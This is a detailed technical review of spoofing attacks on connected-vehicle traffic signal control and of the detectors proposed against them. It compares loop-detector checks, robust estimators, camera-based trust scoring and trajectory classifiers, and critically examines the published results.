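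The window is better suited to attacks that last several cycles than to attacks on a single cycle. The −5.1 stays in the input for two more cycles, moving to second place and then to third. A forest picks its features at random and gives the latest one no special weight, so it may flag those two cycles even if they are clean. Wang attacked randomly chosen cycles, so some of the false alarms in the tests may come from these older values.

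After an alarm, Wang and colleagues replace the travel-time estimate with the loop detector's estimate, so a false alarm does little harm if the detector is accurate. They also suggest blending the two estimates, but don't make clear which method produced their results. In this example, a blend with equal weights would give about 17.6 cars and remove only half of the error.

### Why robust regression misses small changes

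In this example, the third car has the largest residual, although its report is accurate. The last car's report is false by 6 seconds but lies exactly on the fitted line. A method that looks for outliers among the reports would therefore suspect the third car first. Wang compared the loop-based check with three methods of this kind.

Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so one residual of 10 seconds counts as much as a hundred residuals of 1 second. Huber regression squares only residuals smaller than a chosen threshold, and above it the penalty grows linearly. All five residuals in the example are below 3 seconds, so a 3-second threshold still gives 20.1 cars. A threshold just above 2 seconds would reduce the influence of the third car, the accurate one.

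RANSAC (random sample consensus) rejects a line fitted to a few random cars if too many of the others lie outside a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 seconds, it would accept the false line, because every car lies within 3 seconds of it. With a tolerance of 1 second, it would pick out the first three cars and give the right answer, but only because accurate delays in this example have no scatter. On a real road, such a strict tolerance would reject many accurate reports.

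TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced in 2018, alternates between fitting a line and selecting the points closest to it. Suppose it starts from the line fitted to all five cars and keeps the best three. It keeps the first, second and last cars, and the line fitted to them gives 19.7 cars. These three are also closest to the new line, so the procedure stops, having discarded an accurate report and kept a false one. A different starting point could lead it to the right answer, but the authority could not tell from the reports which answer was right.

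The tests show the same weakness. Wang applied between 10 and 110 steps of the attack, each falsifying the data a little more, and averaged the results over more than a hundred signal cycles. Huber regression and TRIM made no real difference after 10 or 30 steps, but they reduced the error significantly after more than 50, when the false reports had begun to stand out. RANSAC hardly helped. With the loop data, the error rose only from 4.5 per cent at 10 steps to 7 per cent at 110. Wang attributes this rise to attacks that the detector missed and so did not correct.

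These percentages measure how far the estimates are from those that clean travel times would have given, not from the true queue. They include the error caused by the attack but not ordinary estimation error, so an authority would see lower accuracy in use.

### Finding the vehicles with false reports

The tagging step uses the coil's estimate to settle what the reports alone cannot. Wang borrows RANSAC's random sampling but judges each line by how well its queue length agrees with the coil:

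1. Pick some of the cycle's cars at random and fit a line to their delays.
2. Compute the queue length from that line.
3. Keep the line if its queue length is closer to the coil's estimate than that of any line so far.
4. After a fixed number of tries, tag each car whose delay is further from the best line than a set threshold.

In the example, there are ten ways to pick three cars out of five. The first three cars give a queue of 15.0 cars, which matches the loop detector exactly, while the other nine groups give between 19 and 25. The search therefore selects the line through the first three cars. The last two cars are each 6 seconds away from that line, so a threshold of 4 seconds tags only those two.

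This success depends on the accuracy of the coil's estimate. If the coil estimated 18 cars instead of 15, the best match would be the first, third and last cars, which give 19. No car is more than 2.5 seconds from their line, so the same threshold would tag none and miss both falsified reports.

The search also needs some accurate reports, so it cannot work if the attacker has changed every delay in the cycle, although the discrepancy in queue length can still raise an alarm. Another weakness is that a line has two parameters, but the search compares only the queue length. Any line that reaches zero after 60 seconds matches the coil, whatever its slope. With many cars to choose from, a group that includes false reports could produce such a line by chance, and the accurate reports might then be far from it. Requiring most of the remaining cars also to fit the line, as ordinary RANSAC does,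 would make this less likely.

### Two very different sets of results

Both works simulate one intersection with fixed signal timings in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Wang added random measurement errors to the travel times, with standard deviations of 3 and 5. Wang and colleagues also ran a test on recorded vehicle paths from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), an American research dataset. In the table, queue error is the mean absolute percentage error.

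| | 2023, error of 3 | 2023, error of 5 | 2024, simulation | 2024, NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacked cycles: precision | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Detecting attacked cycles: recall | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Detecting attacked cycles: F1 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Queue error before correction | 18% | 28% | 26% | 54% |
| Queue error after correction | 14% | 25% | 4% | 8% |
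| Tagging vehicles: precision | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Tagging vehicles: recall | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Tagging vehicles: F1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The 2023 detector missed two-fifths of the attacked cycles, and about two-fifths of its alarms were false. Tagging worked much worse. Only about a fifth of the vehicles with falsified data were tagged, and two out of three tagged vehicles had unaltered data. Wang says this was probably because the changes to individual delays were small compared with the measurement noise, and because only a few vehicles in each cycle had false data, so even a low error rate among the rest produced many wrong tags.

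In 2024 almost all of these problems disappeared. Wang and colleagues don't mention the earlier figures or explain the improvement. They describe the detector in general terms and list possible refinements, such as accounting for the benchmark's uncertainty or using models that predict traffic over space and time. They leave the details to a full paper, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal, so it is unclear whether the tested detector used any of these refinements.

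Two other explanations fit the figures. One is that the 2024 data were less noisy. After correction, the error in the simulation was only 4 per cent. Cycles without an alarm keep their travel-time estimates, so if the average covers all cycles, as it does in the dissertation, those estimates must also have been accurate. In 2023, reducing the measurement error from 5 to 3 raised the detection F1 from 0.33 to 0.59, and a further reduction might well have raised it more.

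The other explanation is that the 2024 attacks did more damage and so were easier to detect. Correction removed 4 percentage points of error in the main 2023 test, but 22 in the 2024 simulation and 46 on the NGSIM data. Better detection accounts for part of the difference, but correction can't remove more error than an attack caused. On the NGSIM data, the average queue estimate was off by about half before correction. Each falsified delay may still have been within the attacker's limit, but an error that large is hard to miss when the estimate is compared with loop detector data.

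Neither explanation is certain, and both may apply. If both do, the two works describe different conditions rather than an early and an improved version of the defence. The 2023 figures would then be a better guide to small attacks in noisy traffic, and the 2024 figures to heavy attacks at intersections where the two estimates normally agree.

The NGSIM test is also less realistic than the label "real-world data" suggests. The travel times come from recorded vehicle paths with virtual trip lines placed across them, and Wang and colleagues added the attacks themselves. They don't explain where the matching loop data came from. If they calculated the loop data from the same recorded paths, the benchmark would be free of the miscounts and faults of a physical coil. For Sybil attacks, which add invented vehicles, they write only that the observations were similar, without giving figures.

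### Errors in the published figures

Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.87 for tagging on the NGSIM data, but these figures are inconsistent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.89 × 0.74 / (0.89 + 0.74), or 0.81. Averaging over several runs can't explain the gap, because the average of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. A recall of 0.85 would produce the stated F1, so one of the figures may be a misprint, but the abstract repeats both 0.74 and 0.87. The lower F1 is safer to use.

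The dissertation's measure of queue error is ambiguous as well. According to the text, Wang compares each estimate with the true queue from the simulator. The printed formula uses the coil's estimate instead:

error = average over all cycles of |Q_m − Q_d| / Q_d

Here Q_m is the travel-time estimate and Q_d is the coil's. If the calculation followed this formula, every corrected cycle would count as error-free, because its estimate is the coil's value. The 14 per cent would then come only from uncorrected cycles and would leave out the coil's errors. If the text is right instead, the 14 per cent includes those errors and is a fair measure of accuracy.

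The third problem concerns contamination, the Isolation Forest's sensitivity setting.

| Contamination | Precision | Recall | F1 | Queue error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 14% |

When the setting doubled, the detector raised fewer alarms and caught fewer attacks, although a higher setting should increase both, as it did in the GPS tests. The number of alarms per attacked cycle, calculated by dividing recall by precision, fell from 1.03 to 0.66.

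In standard software, the contamination setting changes only the alarm threshold, so the same forest can't raise fewer alarms at a higher setting. Swapped columns would explain the pattern, as might a separate forest for each setting or a different definition of contamination. Wang recommends a low setting to catch more attacks, but an authority should test this on its own data first, because in standard software a low setting would catch fewer.

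### What the travel times add where a coil exists

The comparison with Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM is somewhat uneven because those methods received no loop data. A stricter comparison would be with the simplest defence, which is to use the coil's estimate in every cycle and ignore the travel times. An attacker who can falsify only phone data could not affect that estimate. Wang describes the coil's estimates as very close to the true queue in the simulation, but neither work gives their average error, so readers cannot tell whether the detector produces better queue estimates than the coil alone.

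Correction seems to have made little difference in 2023. The corrected error remained at 14 per cent when the number of alarms fell by a third between the two contamination settings. If the coil had been much more accurate than the phones in those cycles, using it less often should have visibly increased the error.

At an intersection with a loop detector, travel times can still serve as a backup when the detector fails, and comparing the two may reveal a faulty detector as well as false reports. For a road network, the greatest benefit would come from tagging, because only tags extend the detector's protection to the many intersections without one. The two works also disagree most on tagging, with an F1 of 0.26 in one and 0.94 in the other.

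Wang argues that missing a falsified vehicle is worse than tagging an honest one, since data from other intersections can clear the honest one later. When Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking the same vehicles at two intersections, tagging recall rose by about 30 per cent. They don't say which dataset they used, but it can't be the simulation in the table, where recall was already 0.92. On the NGSIM data, a relative increase of 30 per cent would raise recall from 0.74 to about 0.96.

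Both ideas require the authority to recognise a vehicle when it reaches the next intersection. The privacy design for virtual trip lines was meant to prevent this, and V2X pseudonyms also make it difficult. An authority could keep records unlinkable and accept that tags expire at each intersection, or it could link the records and hold a partial history of where people drive. As a compromise, it could link only the records of tagged vehicles, but at the 2023 precision, two-thirds of the people it followed would have done nothing wrong.

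### Protecting queue estimates without a coil

Where there is no loop detector, careful use of the vehicle reports can still stop crude attacks. *Secure Connected Vehicle-based Traffic Signal Systems Against Data Spoofing Attacks*, by Ma, Zhang and Nejad, starts from a weakness in I-SIG, a signal control system developed in a USDOT programme. I-SIG estimates the queue's length mainly from where the last connected vehicle stopped, so one car that reports a false position far back can make the queue appear much longer.

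Their alternative makes a separate estimate from each connected car. It uses the car's place in the queue, r, the number of connected cars that report a position behind it, k, and the penetration rate, ρ. If 40 per cent of cars are connected and two connected cars are behind this one, there are probably about 2/0.4 = 5 cars behind it in all. The most likely queue length is therefore roughly

r + k/ρ

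The researchers obtain it by maximising a likelihood, which gives the same answer apart from rounding.

Suppose a queue of 15 cars has connected cars in places 2, 5, 8, 10, 13 and 15, and an attacker sends a signed message that falsely reports a car in place 50. The six connected cars in the queue each give an estimate of 17 or 18, because each counts the false car as one more behind it, and the false report gives 50. The median of the seven estimates is 17 and the mean is 22, while a method that used only the last car would give 50.

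Ma and colleagues combine the estimates with a Huber estimator, which has one setting that determines where the result lies between the mean and the median. It applies the idea behind Huber regression to a list of numbers instead of a line. It works better here than against the attack on travel times, which makes small changes that together tilt the line. Here, a car that claims to be 35 places behind the real queue produces a clear outlier among six estimates that nearly agree.

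In simulations, the method reduced the attackers' ability to distort the queue by 86.6 per cent with one attacking car, 79.3 per cent with two and 70.4 per cent with three. These figures are for the most damaging attack Ma and colleagues found after trying every combination of false positions up to place 50. Without an attack, the method was about as accurate as I-SIG's approach. When half of all cars were connected, the error in a 20-car queue was around two cars.

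The robust estimate is limited by the number of honest connected cars. If 10 per cent of cars are connected, a queue of 20 contains only two honest connected ones on average. Three attackers would outnumber them, and the method would do little better than relying on the last car. A coil doesn't have this limit because it registers every car, connected or not, and a few false reports can't override its reading. The two defences could also be combined by comparing the coil's reading with the robust estimate instead of the ordinary one, so that an attacker would have to get past both.

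In *Queue Length Estimation Based Defence Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) combine traffic waves, the principle behind the loop method, with Bayesian prediction to reduce the effect of false data on signal control. They tested the approach in the VISSIM traffic simulator. Such predictions could provide a rough benchmark for signal cycles when a loop detector is out of order.

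All of these queue results come from simulations or recorded paths with artificial attacks. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for connected vehicles, describes a project that compares traffic data with historical patterns and other data sources. The plan includes building the defences into commercial radio units and signal controllers and testing them at the site. A trial there with working loop detectors could measure how much the two queue estimates differ on an ordinary day, which would indicate whether the 2023 or the 2024 results are closer to what an authority could achieve.

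## Checking messages sent to traffic signals against roadside cameras

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) showed in simulation that a single car sending false messages can make I-SIG, the signal controller that Ma and colleagues tried to protect, perform worse than an ordinary signal. In earlier trials at real intersections in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, I-SIG had reduced total vehicle delay by 26.6 per cent.

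The attacking car has a valid certificate, so the controller accepts its basic safety messages even though they contain a false position or speed. The car can send them even while parked nearby. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* that the signal's own hardware or firmware prevents conflicting directions from getting a green light together, whatever data the controller receives. The main danger is therefore congestion rather than collisions.

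### The two estimates that one car can mislead

I-SIG plans in stages, and each stage contains the green lights for one of the two crossing roads. Before each stage, it takes a snapshot of the latest message from every connected car near the intersection. It estimates when each car will reach the stop line, then searches for the signal plan with the least total delay.

If fewer than 95 per cent of cars are connected, I-SIG also has to estimate where the unconnected cars are. In each lane, it assumes there is one standing car every 6.56 metres up to the last connected car that has stopped.

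An attacker can mislead either estimate. If a car seems to be approaching very slowly, its estimated arrival time is late, and the signal may stay green for it while real cars wait on the other road. A false report of a car stopped 260 metres back in an empty lane produces an estimated queue of about 40 cars.

One late arrival matters, even though a snapshot of an intersection typically includes more than 100 cars, because I-SIG plans only two stages ahead by default. Each direction gets one green light in the plan, and that green has to serve every car heading for it, including the last. The developers told Chen and colleagues that planning three stages took more than 3 seconds on their roadside unit, which was too risky when a plan has to be ready in 5 to 7 seconds. Without an attack, planning two stages ahead added only 6.5 per cent to the delay compared with planning five.

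Chen and colleagues tried every possible false arrival time on 873 simulated snapshots. With all cars connected, the most damaging one increased total delay by 68.1 per cent on average. I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4 per cent of its level without the system, so under attack the delay would be 23.4 per cent higher than without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

They then ran hour-long attacks on a simulated copy of a real intersection, using traffic volumes they had counted from video. The table gives the increase in total delay.

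| Share of cars connected | False arrival time, planning two stages ahead | False queue, planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | not applicable |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

A faster roadside computer would solve only part of the problem. With all cars connected, planning five stages ahead reduced the effect of false arrival times from 67 to 5 per cent. But while many cars are unconnected, the false queue remains, and with five stages its effect builds up. A longer plan can make real cars wait for a later green, and the next false message can delay them again. In the simulations, left-turn lanes eventually overflowed and blocked the lanes beside them. During one such jam, 22 per cent of cars took over 7 minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

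These figures are for an attacker who knows I-SIG's algorithm and can run it to choose the false data. Other controllers may react differently, but I-SIG is not the only one with this weakness. The University of Minnesota's *Cybersecurity of connected and automated vehicles via traffic anomaly detection* describes a project in which false reports also worsened traffic at signals controlled by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error.

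### Extending a check beyond the camera's range

I-SIG gets all its information about a car from the car itself, so Chen and colleagues suggested comparing the messages with data from roadside sensors. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed such a check in 2023, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. It works with cameras or roadside LiDAR and requires no changes to the cars. Some intersections already have suitable cameras for counting traffic or catching drivers who run red lights.

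A traffic camera can locate vehicles only up to about 100 metres away, while V2X messages arrive from more than 300 metres. The 2018 attack usually placed its false cars near the far end of the V2X range. Covering the whole approach would take several cameras in each direction, so the detector uses the cars in view to estimate where those farther out should be.

It gives every connected car i a suspicion score:

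s_i = ‖x_i^c − x_i^p‖

Here x_i^c is the state the car reports and x_i^p is its physical state, as measured or estimated from the roadside. A state includes the time, lane, distance from the intersection, speed and heading, but the score normally compares only the distances. If a car reports that it is 60 metres from the intersection and the camera locates it at 62, its score is 2 metres. Shen and colleagues call this step trust assignment, and it starts with the cars in view and moves outward.

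### Newell's car-following model

For cars out of view, the detector relies on a model that the traffic engineer Gordon Newell published in 2002. In Newell's model, a driver repeats the path of the car ahead after a short delay and a fixed distance behind it:

x_follow(t + τ) = x_lead(t) − d

The delay τ is roughly the driver's reaction time, and d is the spacing between stopped cars, measured from the front of one to the front of the next. At a steady speed v, the spacing between moving cars is therefore

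s = v·τ + d

Suppose the leading car is travelling at 15 metres a second, τ is 1.5 seconds and d is 7 metres. The next car should be 15 × 1.5 + 7 = 29.5 metres behind it.

Spacing varies between drivers. Shen and colleagues give typical ranges of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for τ and 6.0 to 9.6 metres for d, so the spacing at 15 metres a second can be anywhere from 21 to 35 metres. A car sending accurate data could therefore easily have a score of 6 to 8 metres. The model is more precise in slow traffic, because the delay then accounts for less of the spacing.

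Errors may also add up from car to car. Shen and colleagues don't specify whether the detector measures each spacing from the estimated or the reported position of the car ahead. If it uses estimated positions and five cars in a row each keep 5 metres more than the expected distance, its estimate for the last car would be 25 metres off. If it uses reported positions, the errors wouldn't add up, but a false car could become the reference point for the honest car behind it.

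### Finding cars that send no messages

The model gives the wrong answer when an unconnected car is between two connected ones, so the detector waits for later camera frames. When an unconnected car comes into view, the detector identifies the car ahead of it and works out where the unconnected car must have been at the time of the snapshot.

Suppose cars are approaching a red light at 5 metres a second, so their normal spacing is 5 × 1.5 + 7 = 14.5 metres. The camera covers the last 91 metres, and the speed limit is 18 metres a second.

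| Car | Distance from intersection (m) | How the detector checks it | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, connected | 80 | The camera measures its position | 0 |
| B, unconnected | 94.5 | The camera picks it up 0.7 seconds later, behind A | none |
| C, connected | 109 | It should be 14.5 m behind B | 0 |
| D, false | claims to have stopped at 280 | It has no car close ahead, so it should be driving at the speed limit | 20 |

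If the detector had missed car B, it would have predicted that car C was directly behind car A, at 94.5 metres, and given a score of 14.5 to a car that was sending accurate messages.

Car D shows what happens when there is no car close enough to follow. At the speed limit, the normal spacing would be 18 × 1.5 + 7 = 34 metres, so the detector ignores any leading car farther away than that. It then accepts the reported position and checks only the speed, which it converts into a distance:

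s_i = |(v_i − v_f)·τ + d|

Here v_i is the reported speed and v_f is the speed limit. For car D, the result is |−18 × 1.5 + 7| = 20 metres.

The formula looks slightly wrong as printed. It gives a score of 7 to a car driving at the speed limit and 0 to one driving 4.7 metres a second slower. Shen and colleagues probably meant to take the absolute value of the speed difference before adding d, which would give car D a score of 34.

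The calculation is simpler for an unconnected car with no leader. The detector assumes that the car drove at a constant speed until it came into view, and calculates its earlier movement from that. If an unconnected car doesn't come into view during the waiting time, the detector misses it.

### Removing a suspect and planning again

A high score doesn't prove that a car is sending false data. A driver changing lanes, for example, doesn't follow the car ahead as Newell's model describes. Every snapshot also has a highest score, even when all cars are sending true data. Shen and colleagues therefore add a test called remove-and-rerun, which checks whether a suspect car is making the signal plan worse.

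The detector takes the five cars with the highest scores. For each one, it deletes the car from the snapshot, runs I-SIG again and compares the predicted total delay, F, with the original. It raises an alarm if

(F(all cars) − F(all cars except the suspect)) / F(all cars) ≥ ε

where ε is the alarm threshold. If I-SIG predicts 1,000 seconds of total delay with the suspect and 800 without it, the reduction is 20 per cent.

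Deleting a car that sent true data usually reduces the total too, because its own waiting time disappears. A car that would have waited 20 seconds accounts for 2 per cent of a 1,000-second total, so the threshold has to be higher than 2 per cent.

Deleting a car that sends accurate messages can reduce the predicted delay much more when few cars are connected. Suppose a real queue has 15 cars, and only those in places 3, 7 and 15 are connected, all sending accurate messages. If the detector deletes the last one, I-SIG estimates a queue of only seven cars and predicts far less delay. Such a car would normally have a low score, but the detector always tests five suspects, which is a fifth of the connected cars if 25 of 100 are connected.

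### Results in simulation

Shen and colleagues tested the detector in VISSIM using the real intersection layout and traffic volumes from the 2018 study. The cameras covered 91 metres and at first made no errors. In this test, the detector analysed saved snapshots offline, so it could use camera frames from any later time.

The false positive rate is the share of clean snapshots that raised an alarm. The last five columns give the share of attacked snapshots that the detector caught at different false positive rates.

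| Share of cars connected | Estimate attacked | Attacked snapshots | 7% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Arrival time | 102 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | Queue length | 224 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| 50% | Queue length | 214 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | Queue length | 194 | 95.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 69.6% | 0% |

The detector caught at least 95 per cent of attacks with at most 7 per cent false positives. When all cars were connected, it made no mistakes.

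The study counts positives by snapshot rather than by vehicle. The published percentages match whole numbers of attacked snapshots (95.4 per cent, for example, is 185 out of 194). Each attacked snapshot contained one false car, so counting vehicles would give the same share of attacks caught. The false positive rate would be much lower, because the study counts a clean snapshot with dozens of honest connected cars only once. The study doesn't give the number of honest cars accused in attacked snapshots, which an authority would need to know before tagging vehicles or reporting them for revocation.

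A 4,000-second simulation produced 70 to 140 snapshots, or one every 30 to 60 seconds. At a false positive rate of 7 per cent, about one in 14 clean snapshots would raise an alarm.

The results in the bottom two rows fall to almost zero when no false positives are allowed. This means that in at least one snapshot without an attack, deleting an honest car must have reduced the predicted delay by more than deleting the attacker did in nearly every attacked snapshot. Shen and colleagues attribute most of the errors to congestion. When an honest car stopped in an empty lane while waiting to merge into the queue in the next lane, I-SIG inferred that unconnected cars were queued ahead of that car. They suggest combining several snapshots before flagging a car as an attacker, which should help because these situations seldom last.

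The two steps depend on each other. Ranking by score alone put the false car first in 89 to 93 per cent of attacked snapshots and always in the top five. Using both steps was clearly more accurate than raising an alarm whenever a score passed a threshold.

Two features of the test make the results look somewhat better than they might be in service. The researchers used the test results to find the best detection rate for each false positive rate, but an authority would have to set its threshold in advance and might need a different one as more cars become connected. They also tested false arrival times only with all cars connected, although the 2018 study found that this attack was just as effective with 50 or 75 per cent connected, provided that I-SIG used its default two-stage planning. The table therefore doesn't show how well the detector would handle that attack over the next couple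 of decades, while connected and unconnected cars share the road.

### Camera errors and satellite errors

To test the effect of camera errors, Shen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 metres for position and 1.47 metres a second for speed, based on published measurements. They then doubled and tripled the noise. Detection hardly changed when at least 75 per cent of cars were connected, and it became only slightly worse when fewer were.

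We can use Newell's model to see why. At triple noise, the position error is 5.1 metres and the speed error is 4.4 metres a second. Multiplying the speed error by τ = 1.5 seconds gives another 6.6 metres of position error, so the combined error in the next car's estimated position is √(5.1² + 6.6²), or about 8 metres. The false cars were usually more than 18 metres from where the model placed them, because an attacker needs a large falsification to cause much delay.

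The noise did not include cars that the camera missed, for example because a truck blocked the view or heavy rain obscured it. An honest connected car that the camera missed would look like a false one. The test also added noise only to the camera data, not to the positions that honest cars reported. Real satellite positions are often off by several metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The detector would then compare that car with the wrong leading car, and if the car was in a lane next to a queue, the resulting score could be large. Inaccurate positions also make it harder to match each message to the right vehicle in the camera image. These errors probably matter more than the noise that Shen and colleagues tested.

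### Running the check while the signal operates

In live use, the detector has to finish before I-SIG makes its next plan. Shen and colleagues timed it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so that they wouldn't have to assume powerful roadside equipment. Calculating the scores took up to 9 seconds and remove-and-rerun took about 6, and they allowed 15.6 seconds in total. The shortest possible stage lasts 22 seconds, made up of two 7-second green lights, each followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 1 second of red on all signals. That leaves about 6 seconds to wait for unconnected cars to come into view.

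The short wait made no difference when all cars were connected and little when 75 per cent were. The effect was largest at 50 per cent, where keeping the detection rate at 98.1 per cent raised the false positive rate from 3 to about 8 per cent. Shen and colleagues explain that the effect was smaller at 25 per cent because there were more unconnected cars to miss but fewer connected ones to check.

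Six seconds is long enough for free-flowing traffic. At 15 metres a second, a car travels 90 metres in that time, so the camera picks up unconnected cars that started up to about 180 metres away. At 5 metres a second, it picks up only those that started within about 120 metres. Cars standing in a long queue beyond the camera's range may not come into view at all. The live check is therefore weakest when there is a long real queue, which is also when an accurate estimate matters most.

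An alarm that arrives one stage late can't prevent the first bad signal plan. That delay is acceptable for congestion attacks, which took about 18 minutes to cause serious jams in the 2018 simulations. A faster computer would shorten the calculation and leave more time to wait for camera frames.

### What an attacker who follows the model could still do

Shen and colleagues tested attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A more careful attacker could make a false car drive as Newell's model predicts. Feng and colleagues had already simulated such an attacker, whose false car deviates as little as possible from normal car-following while still producing the late arrival time or false queue that the attack needs. The false car also keeps a safe distance from the cars around it and never accelerates or brakes harder than a real car could.

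They tested it at Mcity, using simulated traffic and real V2X radio units. Their defence needs no cameras. It compares each car's reported path with those of other cars, groups similar paths and rejects any that don't fit. The attacks did much less damage than those in the 2018 study.

| Share of cars connected | Estimate attacked | Increase in delay without defence | Attacks launched | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
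|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Arrival time | 23.0% | 22 | 21 | 1.1% |
| 50% | Arrival time | 17.6% | 32 | 30 | 4.9% |
| 50% | Queue length | 8.7% | 30 | 21 | 3.7% |

Feng and colleagues report detection rates of 100, 100 and 95.2 per cent. These are higher than the counts in the table imply, apparently because they exclude attacks in signal cycles with too few honest cars for comparison. An authority would be more interested in the detection rate across all attacks, which was only 70 per cent in the last row. Even that figure is rough, because each test included so few attacks.

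Some of the drop in damage may be due to the different intersection and traffic, but the need to look normal clearly restricted the attacker. With all cars connected, the attacker had no suitable false path in almost half of the signal cycles. The false cars that did reach their goal could usually be detected because they slowed down while the car ahead was still far off. When Feng and colleagues removed the goal and let the false car drive at normal speed, their defence missed it, but such a car has little effect on the signal. An attacker therefore has to choose between causing more delay and being harder to detect.

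The same applies to the camera-based detector. A false car with the right speed and spacing would get a low score, so it might not be among the five suspects that remove-and-rerun tests. If it joined the back of a real queue, it would add about 2 seconds of green. It could do more harm in an empty lane, because I-SIG normally skips a green light that nobody needs, and one plausible car is enough to make it give that lane at least 7 seconds. In Chen and colleagues' tests of single snapshots with five-stage planning, this alone added 8.9 per cent to the delay. Over an hour the effect would probably be smaller, because real cars often need that green anyway. An hour-long attack in their tests that relied on such small changes added only 4.8 per cent.

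The cameras could help catch these cars too. A car that reports a speed of 15 metres a second at a distance of 300 metres should come into view 14 seconds later. If it doesn't, it stopped, turned off the road or was never there. Shen and colleagues use later camera frames to find unconnected cars but not to confirm that connected cars arrive. This check would need no new equipment. It would take longer than the 6 seconds available in live use, but it could still identify the certificate behind repeated false reports.

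Several false cars would be harder to detect than one. Both the 2018 attack and the detector assume a single attacker, and remove-and-rerun deletes one car at a time. If two false cars both indicate a long queue, deleting either one leaves the other to support the same wrong estimate, so the predicted delay barely falls. The detector could delete suspects in combination, but testing all 31 combinations of five suspects would take more than half a minute on the Raspberry Pi. Ma and colleagues' queue estimate, which they tested with up to three attacking cars, would be a useful addition because it limits the influence of each report without having to identify the false ones.

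Another option is to stop cars from sending false messages. Mcity describes a project that also looked at protecting the software in the car with a Trusted Execution Environment, a part of the processor that other software can't tamper with. This would require suitable hardware in every car, whereas a camera can check cars of any make or age.

### Learning what normal driving looks like

Newell's model covers only how one car follows another in a lane. Later work replaces it with models that learn normal driving from data and can also account for steering. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Ying, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier that checks a car's complete reported path. They designed 13 features, such as average speed, variation in acceleration and how quickly the car's heading changes, and selected the most useful for each type of classifier.

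They trained the classifiers on two kinds of false path. In one, the car slows down for no reason, as in the arrival-time attack on I-SIG. In the other, it drifts sideways at a growing rate, as in FusionRipper. The test set had 203 honest paths and 145 false ones, all from simulation. A support vector machine was right in 97.7 per cent of cases, with seven false alarms and one missed attack. Two classifiers based on decision trees made no mistakes. (The table of results gives their false alarm rate as 203 out of 203, but this must be a misprint because it also lists no false positives.)

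The classifiers also caught all 2,957 paths from six attacks that were not in the training data, though those attacks included crude ones, such as random positions, that simpler checks might also catch. The decision trees needed only two features, average speed and variation in turning, to separate genuine paths from false ones perfectly. Real drivers are more varied than simulated ones, so the separation is unlikely to be as clean on a real road. *Improving Safety Mobility and Cybersecurity with Infrastructure-Assisted Cooperative Driving*, Ying's 2025 doctoral thesis at Purdue University, develops the same approach and trains on the same two attacks. It also derives explicit formulas that imitate the effects of attacks, so researchers can estimate the consequences for traffic safety without simulating every attack in detail.

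These classifiers use reported paths, but a roadside camera would let an authority apply a similar test to the paths that vehicles actually drive. The report *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, January 2026) does this to detect automated cars that have been attacked. Such a car may be sending accurate messages but driving dangerously because it has failed to notice another vehicle. The I-SIG attacker sends false messages, but its car may be driving normally or standing still. A camera can help detect both, but neither check can replace the other.

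In this design, a neural network predicts how a car would normally merge into a roundabout, given its own movement and that of a car already in the roundabout. A second model compares the prediction with the observed path and classifies the difference as suspicious or not. It uses the maximum, minimum and standard deviation of six quantities, including the gap between predicted and observed speed.

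The researchers started with 278 pairs of vehicle paths recorded at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, none of which came close to a crash. They simulated how the merging car would have driven under two attacks. One slows the car's camera software by an average of 2.5 seconds, so it fails to detect the other vehicle in time. The other disrupts V2X communication, so most messages are lost and the rest arrive up to a second late. The first attack led to 251 near-crashes, 49 of which became crashes. The second led to 188 near-crashes, 10 of which became crashes.

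The results below are for paths the researchers kept out of training. The offline version checks a path after the manoeuvre ends, and the online version checks it while the car is still moving.

| | Slowed camera, offline | Slowed camera, online | Disrupted V2X, offline | Disrupted V2X, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 0 of 37 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| False alarms | 0 of 38 | 1 of 37 | 2 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
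| Accuracy | 100% | 96% | 96.43% | 92.86% |
| Average time to detection (s) | | 1.3 | | 2.6 |
| Average time to near-crash (s) | | 2.7 | | 3.0 |

The online accuracy of 96 per cent represents 72 correct answers out of 75, and 92.86 per cent represents 52 out of 56. With samples this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 89 to 99 per cent for the first attack and 83 to 97 per cent for the second. The test therefore can't show that one attack is easier to detect than the other. The detector could miss between about 2 and 23 per cent of V2X attacks.

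All the paths come from one roundabout, and the researchers kept only attacks that brought the vehicles within half a second of a collision. Milder attacks would probably be harder to detect. The test also contained about as many attacks as normal paths, but nearly every path on a real road would be normal.

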